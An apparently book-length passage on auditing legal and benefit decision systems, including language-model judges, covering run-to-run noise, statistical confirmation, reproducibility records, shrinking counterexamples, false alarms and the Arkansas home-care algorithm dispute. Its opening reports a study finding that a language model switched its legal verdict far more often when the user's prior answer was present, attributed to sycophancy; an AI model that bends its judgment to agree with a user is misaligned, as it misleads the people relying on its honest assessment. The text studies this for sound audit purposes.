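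Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed sides in 11% of trials when given the facts and a single argument against its original answer. When the conversation also contained that answer, it changed sides in 55%. The facts and the type of argument were the same, so the law does not explain the difference. Suttle and Lillis attribute it to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. The effect largely disappears when two parties argue opposite sides, because there is no single user to agree with.

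An auditor might also test a monotonicity relation, which requires that giving one side a stronger argument never makes that side lose. But it is hard to decide which argument is stronger. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100, barely more than the 90 expected by chance. Neither ranked GPT-4o's arguments last, although the judge models consistently rated them the least persuasive.

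The auditor could avoid that dispute by weakening an argument in a way that few lawyers would contest. For example, if one side's case depends on a statute, the auditor could delete every reference to the statute from that side's argument and change nothing else. If that side loses with the full argument and wins with the weakened one, the judge has broken the relation.

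## Showing that a counterexample can be repeated

If a judge model rules against a full argument once and in favour of a weakened version once, the edit may not have caused the change. The model might have given two different verdicts if it had judged the full argument twice. Before reporting a counterexample, an auditor has to show that other people who run the same cases will find it too.

### Programs that always give the same verdict

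A result from a fixed program is reproducible if the same version gives the same verdict on the same input. If a second person gets a different verdict, the two runs must have differed in some way. For example, a benefits program may read the current date, so a child who was 17 in the first run may be 18 in the second. The method used to run the program can also matter, as it did when Catala's two methods of running a program rounded amounts differently.

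### Systems whose verdicts vary

When a system's verdicts on the same case vary from run to run, a repeat test should check how often it gives each verdict on each case. Suppose a language model reads bail files and answers "grant" or "deny". An auditor adds a missed court date to a file, which should never make a denial less likely. In ten runs of each file, the model denies bail nine times on the source case and twice on the follow-up case.

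Some of this difference could be chance. If a model denies a case 90% of the time, two runs disagree when the first denies and the second grants (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09) or the reverse (another 0.09). The model therefore disagrees with itself in 18% of pairs of runs. For a yes-or-no verdict with probability p, the rate is

2p(1 − p)

This is the noise floor for that case. It is highest, at 50%, when the model is equally likely to give either verdict. Even if an edit had no effect, an auditor who ran each file once would see the verdict flip 18% of the time. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of moral disputes, surface edits flipped about as many verdicts as asking the same question again, so those flips are not evidence that the edits mattered.

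If the model denies the source case with probability p and the follow-up case with probability q, one run on each case will give different decisions with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). This exceeds the average of the two cases' noise floors by (p − q)², where a case's noise floor is the probability that two runs on it disagree.

| Denial rate, source case | Denial rate, follow-up case | Flips between the cases | Average noise floor |
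|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 18% | 18% |
| 90% | 80% | 26% | 25% |
| 90% | 20% | 74% | 25% |

Small effects are hard to detect from flip rates because the difference is squared. In the second row, the edit lowers the denial rate by ten percentage points but raises the flip rate by only one. Comparing the denial rates directly is more informative, though the auditor would still need about 200 runs of each case to have a good chance of detecting that difference.

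### Testing the difference and confirming it

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. In the bail example, the model denied bail in 11 of the 20 runs. If the edit had no effect, every set of ten runs was equally likely to be the set on the source case. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten runs from 20, and 506 of them include at least nine of the 11 denials. Another 506 include at most two, which is an equally large difference in the other direction. The two-sided p-value is therefore 1,012 / 184,756, or about 0.0055.

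That is strong evidence if the auditor tested only this pair, but an auditor searching for counterexamples may test thousands. Suppose the auditor tests 1,000 pairs and the model denies each case half the time, so no edit has any effect. On average, between two and three pairs will give a p-value of 0.0055 or lower, and the chance of at least one is 92%. If the model instead denies each case 90% of the time, such a result is very unlikely even among 1,000 pairs. Chance findings therefore come mainly from borderline cases.

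The auditor should confirm a selected pair using only fresh runs. These runs also give a fairer estimate of the effect, because a search tends to select pairs whose differences were exaggerated by chance in the original runs.

The auditor should fix the number of fresh runs in advance and make it large enough to detect the difference between the two cases. If the true denial rates are 90% and 20%, ten fresh runs of each case will reach a p-value of 0.0055 or lower only about 65% of the time. Twenty runs of each will do so about 97% of the time. Alternating between the two cases also helps, because a change in the service during the test then affects both equally.

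### A fixed version at temperature zero

Developers often try to make a language model's output repeatable by fixing the model's version and setting its temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each next word, and at zero it should always choose the most likely one. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) tested how much the output still varies when developers do both.

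The study used four judge models on one of Google's cloud platforms. Ten models, including two of the judges, had answered the questions in Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. Ayyagari saved their answers so that only the judges' verdicts could vary. Each judge compared every answer with a reference answer ten times, each time choosing one of the two or declaring a tie. Arena-Hard provided 5,000 comparisons and AlpacaEval 2 8,050.

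Ten runs make 45 pairs of runs. The flip rate is the share of those pairs with different verdicts, averaged over all comparisons.

| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

The judges also scored answers from 1 to 10 on a third benchmark, MT-Bench. On its opening questions, the result of comparing two models' scores changed between runs 0.74% of the time for Haiku and 14.71% for Sonnet 4.6.

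Gemini 2.5 Pro, the study's main judge, gave the same verdict in every run for 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. In the other 12.5%, an average of 39.6% of pairs of runs disagreed. When nine verdicts go one way and one goes the other, 9 of the 45 pairs disagree, or 20%. When the verdicts split evenly, 25 pairs disagree, or 56%. An average of about 40% therefore means that many of these comparisons were far from unanimous.

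An auditor has to measure the noise floor on the cases in the counterexample instead of using Gemini's average flip rate of about 5% for every case. A search near the borderline is likely to select the unstable comparisons, where the flip rate is about eight times as high.

Gemini's overall results were much more stable than its individual verdicts. Its top one, top three and top five contained the same models in all ten runs, and no model switched between beating the reference overall and losing to it. But two Llama models with almost equal scores on AlpacaEval 2 swapped places in four of the ten runs. Sonnet 4.5 was less stable. Its top three on Arena-Hard differed in 51% to 62% of pairs of runs, depending on how ties are broken.

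Random changes in individual verdicts largely cancel out over hundreds of questions, so a stable ranking is weak evidence that any one verdict will repeat. A company choosing between two products may care only about the ranking, but a defendant is affected by whether the single verdict in their case would repeat.

The measured flip rates may be too low because Ayyagari did not turn off caching, in which a provider returns a saved reply instead of running the model again. Differences in caching could also explain part of Haiku's apparent stability. Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning budget the platform allowed, and a larger one might have made its verdicts flip either more or less often.

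Other experiments have found variation at temperature zero. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from one to zero cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 13.9% to 7.9%. One question still had a flip rate of 50%.

Ratings vary more when developers allow random sampling. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judge models rate each answer ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The most consistent models gave their own most common rating 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40% to 50% of the time.

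Girrbach and colleagues propose averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If it gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the weighted rating is 7.4. An auditor with access to these probabilities can compare two cases without running the model many times to estimate how often it gives each rating. The method requires the model to give its rating immediately, so it would not suit a model that first writes out its reasoning.

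### Why identical requests get different answers

Ayyagari suggests three causes but doesn't test them separately. Rounding errors may vary with the number of requests a server processes together. Some models use only some of their parts to process each piece of text, and other users' requests may affect which parts they use. A provider may also use several kinds of hardware. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), users often can't control the hardware.

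Direct evidence supports the first cause. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost when added to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model does a huge number of additions, and a tiny difference can decide which of two almost equally likely words comes next.

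*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the order of addition changes. Servers process several users' requests in one batch, and the most efficient order depends on the size of the batch. The server would give the same output for the same batch every time, but a user can't control how many other people are sending requests.

The company asked a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). After that, his birthplace was "Queens, New York" in 992 and "New York City" in eight. When the company changed the software so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, the best version of the modified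 software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

An auditor who can run a model on software that always adds numbers in the same order can treat the model as a fixed program, as long as the hardware and software stay the same. A repeated verdict may still be fragile, because a different but equally valid order of addition could change it.

### What the witness must contain

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) requires researchers to report a model's exact version, the date of the study, the prompts and every setting they chose. It also recommends reporting default settings, because providers can change them, and publishing complete logs where privacy allows. An auditor testing a judgment system also needs to record the rules in force. The table shows a possible witness for the bail example.

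| What to record | Entry for the bail example |
|---|---|
| Exact inputs | Both files in full, with the instructions sent to the model |
| Version and date | The model name requested, the version the server reported, and the time of each run |
| Rules in force | The county's bail policy on the date of the test |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning budget, maximum reply length and caching, including defaults |
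| Reading the output | The program that extracts "grant" or "deny", and how it treats unclear replies |
| Raw outputs | Every reply in full, including error messages |
| Run counts | 1,000 pairs searched with 20 runs each; one pair confirmed with 40 fresh runs; all failed requests |

A provider can change the software or hardware behind a model without changing its version name. Ayyagari requested models by general names rather than dated versions, and although the version the server reported for each judge stayed constant, that does not rule out such changes. OpenAI supplies a "fingerprint" that helps users detect them, but according to the guidelines, users cannot use it to return to an earlier configuration.

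Providers can also remove settings. In July 2026, Google deprecated the temperature setting in its Gemini developer interface, meaning that it advises developers to stop relying on it.

Errors in reading the output can look like changes in the verdict, or hide real ones. In one of Ayyagari's early tests, the program could not extract a verdict from about 24% of Gemini's replies because they reached the length limit before stating one. When Ayyagari required replies in a fixed format, at least 99.8% of verdicts were readable. If a bail model tends to write longer explanations for denials, discarding cut-off replies would make denials look rarer than they are.

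A time limit can cause a similar problem. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) repeatedly asked language models to list the rules and conditions in a set of instructions. An earlier version of the study reported that models from two Chinese developers were inaccessible. Sarkar later found that the test program stopped waiting after 60 seconds and recorded a connection failure, which may have excluded models that reasoned for longer. Sarkar could not establish the cause because the original models are no longer available, and so withdrew the finding.

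The witness must also state which runs the auditor counted. Sarkar tested some combinations of model and instructions more than once, so the analysis needed a rule for choosing between the results. The models listed exactly the same items every time in 27.6% of the combinations under one reasonable rule and 20.5% under another. An auditor with two batches of runs could choose the one with the larger difference, and readers would not know unless the witness included both.

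### When a provider withdraws the model

Sarkar collected the results between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, the provider had withdrawn four of the eight models in the main ranking, so nobody could repeat the full study through that service. But Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs and could still use them to check the models' accuracy and analyse how their answers differed, which a summary table would not have allowed.

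The problem is common in medical research. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, examined 8,931 mentions of language models in the abstracts of 5,242 papers. In about 42% of the mentions, the provider had already retired the model when the paper appeared or had scheduled its retirement within two years.

Google Cloud typically returns an error for a withdrawn model, so the auditor knows that it is gone. But on 8 October 2026, Google began redirecting developer requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Someone who repeated an old test using the old model name could get different verdicts and wrongly conclude that the original auditor had made a mistake.

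After a provider withdraws a model, others can still use the witness to check whether the cases satisfied the relation's conditions, whether the auditor read the outputs correctly and whether the statistics are right, but they cannot collect new verdicts from it. Running the cases on the model's successor shows whether the successor has the same fault, but cannot confirm or refute the original finding.

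An auditor can ask a second team to repeat the test while the model is still available. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using models with downloadable weights when long-term reproducibility matters, and archiving the weights with the paper. An auditor usually can't choose the model behind a court's or agency's system, but the contract could require the supplier to keep old versions available for testing.

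### Shrinking a counterexample

The two cases in a counterexample found by search often differ in many irrelevant ways. Shrinking removes as many of these differences as possible while preserving the failure, which makes the fault easier to understand and the counterexample easier to check.

Software testers have automated two ways to narrow down what makes a program fail. In property-based testing, a tool such as QuickCheck generates random inputs, checks whether the program satisfies a stated requirement, and tries simpler versions of any input that fails, such as a shorter list or a smaller number. Delta debugging, developed by the computer scientist Andreas Zeller, can start from one input that works and another that fails. It then tries subsets of the differences between them to find a small set that still causes the failure.

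Suppose a fixed bail program recommends level 3 supervision for one defendant and the milder level 2 for another whose record is worse in eight ways:

1. The charge is a felony instead of a misdemeanour.
2. There is an extra conviction.
3. There is a juvenile charge.
4. There is a conviction for violence.
5. There is an earlier jail sentence.
6. There is an extra missed court date in the past two years.
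7. There is another pending charge.
8. There is a missed court date from more than two years ago.

The auditor starts with the first defendant's record and applies only some of the changes at a time. Each change makes the record worse, so the program should never recommend a milder level.

| Changes applied | Milder level than the source case? |
|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Yes |
| 1 to 4 | No |
| 5 to 8 | Yes |
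| 5 and 6 | No |
| 7 and 8 | No |
| 6, 7 and 8 | Yes |
| 6 and 8 | Yes |
| 6 only | No |
| 8 only | No |

Testing eight more of the 256 possible combinations of changes leaves only two changes, each adding a missed court date. The first defendant had already missed one, so the second has missed three. A developer who looks at how the program handles missed dates might find that its table of points stops at two, so a defendant with three gets no points. The original pair, with eight differences, would have given the developer much less idea of where to look.

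The result is minimal in that removing either change makes the failure disappear. It may not be the smallest possible counterexample, because different tests might have led to a single change that causes another failure.

Every intermediate case must also satisfy the relation's conditions. These cases do, because any subset of the eight changes makes the record worse. If the auditor had swapped two people's names throughout a story, undoing only some of the swaps would change who did what, so the auditor would have to treat all the swaps as one change.

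An auditor testing a language model can shrink a bail file by removing sentences, but has to run each version many times. At 20 runs per version, the eight further tests in the example would take 160 runs. A version may also seem to preserve the failure by chance, and every extra test gives this another chance to happen. The auditor therefore has to confirm the final pair with fresh runs of both cases, and should keep the original pair in the witness in case the shortened one does not reproduce the failure.

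## Ruling out false alarms

A violation that repeats in every run can still be a false alarm, meaning that the system did nothing wrong. Suppose an auditor paraphrases a tenancy dispute and accidentally drops the word "not". The model may change its verdict every time, and it may be right to do so. Before reporting a violation, the auditor therefore has to ask four questions:

1. Is the requirement right for this system?
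2. Did the alteration change only what it was meant to change?
3. Does the requirement apply to this particular case?
4. Did the auditor's software read and compare the outputs correctly?

The first three resemble the conditions that Ludwick and Hsiao set for their generated test cases. The fourth concerns the audit itself.

### How many reported violations are real

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) measured how often violations are false alarms. They searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 relations from the 44 that stated relations for language-processing programs. They implemented 36 of these relations for the roughly 560,000 tests that Terragni summarised. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, scoring how positive a text is, and naming the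 relation between two people or things.

The researchers then manually reviewed a sample of up to three violations from each combination of model, task and relation. The paper's introduction puts the sample at 937 violations and its results section at 967. Roughly 60% were real failures. Rare and common violations had equal weight in the sample, so this is not the share of all violations that were real. *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni's (2025) paper on their testing tool, reports that the false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

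Repeating the tests did not separate real failures from false alarms. The researchers reran all 99,099 failing tests nine more times. Of the violations they had reviewed, 21% of the real failures and 23% of the false alarms failed all ten times. About 60% of the violations that repeated every time were real, no more than in the whole sample. Of the false alarms caused by a bad alteration, 46% failed all ten times, because the model received the same faulty text in every run.

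### Is the requirement right?

A relation can be right for one task and wrong for another. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" in a question about buildings should not change the answer, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may correctly raise an enthusiasm score. A relation that requires equal scores for the two versions of the review will therefore produce false alarms.

If one relation produces most of the violations, the auditor should check it again, but it may still be sound. In the Cho study, the relation with the 80% failure rate swaps two people or things and requires the opposite answer, so a model that labels Anna as Ben's mother must label Ben as Anna's child. Cho and colleagues list this relation among those with many failures and few false alarms.

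### Did the alteration change only what it should?

Bad alterations were the most common cause of false alarms in the study. One relation adds a spelling mistake and requires the same answer, but in one test it turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?" A model that can't answer the second question hasn't necessarily made a mistake. An alteration can also change too little. If an edit is supposed to reverse the meaning but leaves it intact, and the relation requires a different verdict, a model that correctly gives the same verdict twice will fail the test.

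*LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a subtler example. A model correctly concludes from "My car has four wheels" that the speaker owns a car. If the auditor changes "car" to "vehicle" in the premise, the conclusion no longer follows, because the vehicle could be a quad bike.

Software can catch some of these changes. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) describes a filter that uses a language model to check whether the original and altered texts imply each other. For example, having a car with four wheels implies having a vehicle with four wheels, but not the reverse, so the filter should reject that edit. A second measure rejects edits that make the text much less natural. These filters are approximate because the models behind them also make mistakes.

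A computer can list every field that differs between two forms, so the auditor only has to look for impossible combinations, such as the unrealistic people that some searches generate. If the inputs are stories, someone has to read both versions, preferably before seeing the verdicts.

### Altering the logic instead of the words

Zhou and colleagues try to avoid accidental changes of meaning by altering a logical formula instead of a sentence. Each of their source cases has premises and a conclusion, written both in English and in first-order logic, a formal language that can express "all" and "some". A program rewrites one of the formulas using a law that preserves its meaning, and a language model translates the result into English. The model under test must classify the conclusion as true, false or unknown, and give the same answer for both versions.

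One such law says that

∀x (Bird(x) → Flies(x)) ≡ ∀x (¬Flies(x) → ¬Bird(x))

The premise on the left is that all birds can fly, and the premise on the right is that anything that cannot fly is not a bird. Each is false exactly when some bird cannot fly. If Tweety is a bird, either premise implies that Tweety can fly.

The researchers used 20 types of alteration and tested 3,091 pairs on six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The models gave inconsistent answers on 21% to 29% of the pairs. In a sample of 360 inconsistencies, the researchers found five false alarms (1.4%). Four came from bad translations into English and one from misreading a reply.

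The true rate of false alarms may be higher. GPT-5.4 screened the 360 violations first, and people checked only the 54 it flagged, so they would have missed any false alarms among the other 306. GPT-5.4 also compared the English text with the altered formula, so it could have missed cases where the original formula misstated the original sentence. Finally, the researchers relied on a temperature of zero to remove random flips, but this setting does not always remove them.

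Even so, this method probably produces far fewer false alarms than editing the words directly. However, it works only on cases that someone can express as premises and a conclusion in formal logic. There is no accepted formula for whether a tenant gave "reasonable" notice or whether a narrator sounds sorry. Some of the alterations are also unlike anything a user would write, such as "TikTok has chat features or video features, or five times five equals one."

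An auditor could still use the method on the part of a judgment that follows explicit rules. If a shop grants refunds when at least two of three conditions hold, the auditor can restate that rule in equivalent ways and leave the facts unchanged. The auditor would need other tests to check whether the model correctly judges a product to be "faulty". The method also misses errors that the model repeats in both versions, which happened in 10% to 29% of the pairs, depending on the model and the instructions.

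### Does the requirement apply to this case?

A requirement that usually holds may fail in a particular case, even if the alteration does what the auditor intended. For example, changing the tense of a passage often makes no difference to the answer. But if the passage says "The tenant owes £400" and the question is whether the tenant is in debt, the model may reasonably answer differently when "owes" is changed to "owed", because the tenant could have paid since then.

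Cho and colleagues put only one of the violations they reviewed in this category, and it came from the relation that changes tense. The problem is probably more common in legal and moral cases, where requirements have exceptions that nobody can list in full.

### Was the output read correctly?

When a model can answer in its own words, two different answers may both be correct. For example, a model asked how Charles II was related to Charles I might say "son" for one version of a text and "successor" for the other. Such answers caused 24% of the false alarms in the relation-naming task. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms occurred because the software did not recognise that "unknown" and a similar reply meant the same thing.

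The software decided whether two answers matched by using a small language model to score their similarity. Terragni points out that this score becomes part of the oracle, so a fault in it can look like a fault in the system under test. The researchers set the score's thresholds to keep 75% of the real failures in a preliminary sample, which reduced false alarms but discarded the other 25%.

Deciding whether one sentence follows from another did not have this problem, because the task allows only three answers. An auditor can also ask a judgment system to choose from a fixed list, though a forced choice can hide that the system would rate two verdicts as reasonable.

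### Errors in the audit's own software

Reading the outputs is only one of the steps where an audit's software can go wrong. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, tested two language models on five public safety benchmarks. They edited the questions to see whether the scores changed when the meaning changed and stayed stable when only the wording did. They describe five kinds of error in their own work:

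- **The edit never reached the model.** One edit changed the labels on the answer options, but the code that wrote the final request ignored the change. On two benchmarks, the model received exactly the same text both times.
- **The software could not read the replies.** It extracted an answer from only 44% of one model's replies on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and counted the rest as wrong.
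- **The software scored the wrong thing.** A score of 99% on CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotypes, looked like excellent fairness. In fact, the software had marked the stereotyped sentence in each pair as the correct answer.
- **The uncertainty calculation separated the pairs.** It drew random samples of the original questions and the edited ones independently, when it should have kept each question together with its edited versions.
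- **One number had two opposite meanings.** On BBQ, a test of social bias, one model's score did not change when the edits swapped demographic groups. The model might have been fair, but its score of 34% on questions with three options suggests that it was mostly guessing.

The evidence for the fourth error is the weakest, because the researchers have no controlled comparison of the results with and without it.

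An edit that never reaches the model can either hide failures or cause false alarms. If the relation being tested requires the same verdict before and after the edit, the system looks perfectly stable. If it requires a different verdict, every test produces a false alarm. An auditor can catch this error by comparing the exact text the model received in each case.

Repairs can also introduce errors. While correcting the first fault, the researchers changed how the software scored a test of toxic language. The new code looked for two words among the model's 50 most likely next words. Usually neither was on the list, so the code fell back on a default label and reported that changes in wording had no effect. The researchers noticed the error only when they inspected the probabilities behind the scores.

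They then applied a set of checks to all ten combinations of model and benchmark.

| Result of the checks | Combinations |
|---|---|
| The edits or the measure did not suit the benchmark | 3 |
| Nobody had validated the scoring method | 3 |
| The results failed a numerical check | 2 |
| The results passed the checks in use but remained exploratory | 2 |
| Confirmed | 0 |

The procedure required six checks, and two of them were still only proposals, so no combination could have been confirmed. Having zero confirmed combinations therefore does not show that every finding was false. Changing the meaning moved the score about 8 times as much as changing the wording in one exploratory combination, and about 13 times as much in the other.

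### Who confirms a violation

Experts are the natural choice to confirm a violation, but they agree more readily on some questions than on others. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong calculations. The researchers examined 316 alleged mistakes and confirmed 263 (83%). They and GPT-5 agreed less about which of the confirmed mistakes were substantive, a question that, like a bail decision, takes more judgment than checking a calculation. GPT-5 labelled 76 as substantive and the researchers 86, but only 62 were on both lists.

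Experts can also miss errors that nobody points out to them. *One note in three* (2026), a study of medical notes written by AI, cites a company's finding that clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. In the study's own checks, clinicians upheld 20 of 21 alleged errors in one sample and 12 of 12 in another, but the samples were small and one of the study's authors did most of the checking. The study warns that when a clinician agrees that a note contains no error, this is weaker evidence than it looks.

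When two people review each violation independently, researchers can measure how often reviewers disagree. Cho and colleagues instead divided their violations among three reviewers, so their 60% figure depends on one person's judgment of each violation.

Reviewers don't always need to know the right answer to confirm a violation. In Cho and colleagues' example, a passage says that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and the question asks which geological features glaciers form. GPT-4o answered "unknown", then "cirque" after the tool added extra spaces. The researchers consider "unknown" correct because, they say, a cirque forms glaciers and not the reverse. Geologists would disagree, since glaciers carve cirques. But the violation is real either way, because extra spaces can't change which answer is right.

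Using other models as reviewers is cheap, and several models can find more errors than one. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. In each of the seven that they all missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that an altered case still contains all the important information.

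### Asking critics for specific errors

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for people to check answers that are too long or difficult to verify in full. Another model, the critic, must allege a specific error and supply evidence that a person can check by reading a short excerpt. The person upholds the claim, rejects it or leaves it unresolved. An answer may still be wrong even if no critic proves an error in it.

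The researchers tried this with eight models that wrote mathematics questions, answered them and criticised one another's answers. A panel of models upheld 566 claims, rejected 10 and sent 44 to people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science. When one of these people was unsure, a second reviewed the claim, and a third settled any disagreement. As in the LGMT review, people did not check cases where the models agreed, so they could not catch a mistake the whole panel made.

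The approach suits mathematics because a person can often check an alleged error without checking the rest of the answer. Suppose an answer relies on the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. A critic can refute it by submitting n = 40, which gives 1,681, or 41 × 41. Likewise, a critic of a sorting program can submit a list that the program puts in the wrong order, and the person checking can run the program on that list without understanding the code.

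Claims about judgments are harder to check in isolation. A critic might allege that a verdict gave too little weight to a tenant's two months' notice. Rereading the sentence about the notice won't settle this, because how much the notice should count depends on the other facts and on the standard being applied. Marro and colleagues leave open whether their method can work for ethics or policy analysis.

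A relation makes part of the problem easier to check, because anyone can compare two bail forms field by field. In two long stories, however, any sentence might contain an exception, so the system's defenders should have to point to the sentence they rely on.

### Reporting disputed cases

Some disagreements will remain after all the checks. Software security has the same problem. The CVE Program runs a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and according to CVE Board minutes, some participants thought that deciding whether an issue is a vulnerability can be complex and ambiguous. The program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy* allows the catalogue to include contested entries with the tag "DISPUTED". The program's podcast episode *CVE Records States and Tags* distinguishes this tag from the status "REJECTED" and explains that a dispute can be temporary or indefinite.

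An auditor of a judgment system could adapt this practice as follows:

1. Review every violation, or a random sample if there are too many. If a model screens them first, have people check some of those it did not flag.
2. Give each violation to two people who know the standard. They answer the first three questions before seeing the verdicts, then check how the software read the outputs.
3. Ask a third person to settle disagreements about facts, such as whether an edit deleted a sentence.
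4. Do not settle disagreements about the standard by majority vote. Record each interpretation and the reasons for it.
5. Give each violation one of the statuses in the table, and publish the number in each group.

| Status | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | The violation passes all four checks |
| Disputed | The reviewers agree on the facts but have different, reasoned interpretations of the standard |
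| False alarm | The reviewers agree that the violation fails a check, and the report says which one |
| Unresolved | The evidence needed for a check is missing |

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 pairs and finds 40 apparent violations, of which 22 are confirmed, 6 are disputed, 11 are false alarms and 1 is unresolved. The auditor can report a confirmed failure rate of 2.2%, which would rise to 2.9% if every disputed and unresolved case were a failure. Readers who accept one side's interpretation of the standard can calculate their own rate from the published cases.

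The report should also list the errors the auditor found in the audit's own software. Li and colleagues recommend recording how each error was discovered, what the wrong result looked like and how much the correction changed it. If a court or agency later settles a disputed interpretation, the auditor can change the status of the affected cases but keep the original entries, so readers can see what changed and why.

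## What a confirmed counterexample shows and what it does not

After an auditor confirms a counterexample, the people responsible for the system may still dispute what it proves, arguing that the program did what it was meant to do or that such failures are rare. The first argument was central to a dispute over home care in Arkansas.

### The Arkansas home care algorithm

ARChoices is an Arkansas program that pays aides to help disabled and elderly people at home with tasks such as bathing, dressing and eating. It is part of Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. *ARChoices*, a guide for participants by the non-profit law firm Legal Aid of Arkansas, describes how the state set their hours of help. Until the end of 2015, a nurse interviewed each person and decided the number of hours. From January 2016, the nurse still asked more than 280 questions, but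 a computer program used about 60 of the answers to sort the person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of weekly hours.

Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had been getting the maximum of 56 hours a week. The program cut her hours to 32, although her condition had not improved. Ethel Jacobs, who was 90 and bedridden with advanced dementia, went from 46 hours to 35. A state review in May 2016 found that 47% of participants, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. The state defended the change as a move to an objective method, because it thought nurses' decisions were open to favouritism.

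Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid, took the state to court and kept a list of what he called "algorithmic absurdities". Among his complaints were these:

- An assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems, because the person was an amputee.
- Catching pneumonia could reduce a person's hours by moving them into a different group.
- Repeat assessments of people whose condition had not changed gave very different scores.
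- For some people, a score of 3 instead of 4 on a single item took away dozens of hours a month.

Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who designed the algorithm, denied the complaint about pneumonia and said studies suggested inconsistent assessments were rare. On the last complaint, he said such systems always have problems with people at the margin.

A federal court heard Jacobs's case in October 2016. During Fries's testimony, De Liban asked him whether he could work out a person's group himself from their assessment. Fries did this for Jacobs. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation, and the state promised to restore her hours. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas, the software had put Jacobs in a group for people with less severe needs.

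The company that ran the software had used a version of the algorithm that did not count diabetes. It had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours. The company's president called the cerebral palsy problem "an error on our part". He did not call the omission of diabetes an error, and New York used the same version of the algorithm.

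Fries later reported to the state that leaving out diabetes had negatively affected about 19% of all beneficiaries, but he denied that it was an error. He called the choice between the two versions a "very, very marginal call", although his report described the more widely used one as a "slightly better" match for Arkansas.

### What the recalculation settled

Fries's recalculation compared two results for the same recorded answers. It showed that the software had not put Jacobs in the group that its designer's method gave, and people could see this without agreeing on how much care she needed. The cerebral palsy problem was equally clear because the company accepted that its program did not follow the algorithm.

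Running assessments through both versions can also show who loses hours when the program ignores diabetes, but not which version Arkansas should use. The lost hours resulted from an error if the state had chosen the version that counts diabetes, or from a policy that people could criticise on other grounds if it had deliberately chosen the other version.

The disagreement over pneumonia is easier to settle. An auditor could take one assessment, add pneumonia, leave every other answer alone and run both versions through the program. One pair in which the hours fell would prove De Liban's claim that adding pneumonia can lower them.

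The cut to Dobbs's hours is weaker evidence because one figure came from a nurse and the other from the program, and either could have been wrong. The state quietly restored her hours around the time the cerebral palsy error came to light, and De Liban suspects the error was the reason.

No recalculation could show that 35 hours a week was too few for Jacobs, because the algorithm determines how much care one group gets relative to another, while state officials choose the actual hours. According to Legal Aid's guide, the state admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind its choice.

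The courts did not settle that question either. In Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the federal court ruled for Jacobs because the state had not properly explained the cut to her. It rejected her claim that the program had no ascertainable standards, a claim the judge later described as the core of the case.

In May 2018, a state court barred Arkansas from using the algorithm. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* explains that the public notice of the new rule had not adequately described the change. Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019) records that the state then adopted the rule again with proper notice and the court lifted the ban. Neither decision was therefore a finding on whether the algorithm's results were right.

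At one point before the federal ruling, 196 people had appealed their cuts and nine had won, mostly on procedural grounds. The low number of wins does not show that errors were rare, because people could not see the calculation and so could not challenge it. Senior officials testified that even they could not explain the algorithm.

### Medicaid refusals in Michigan and other states

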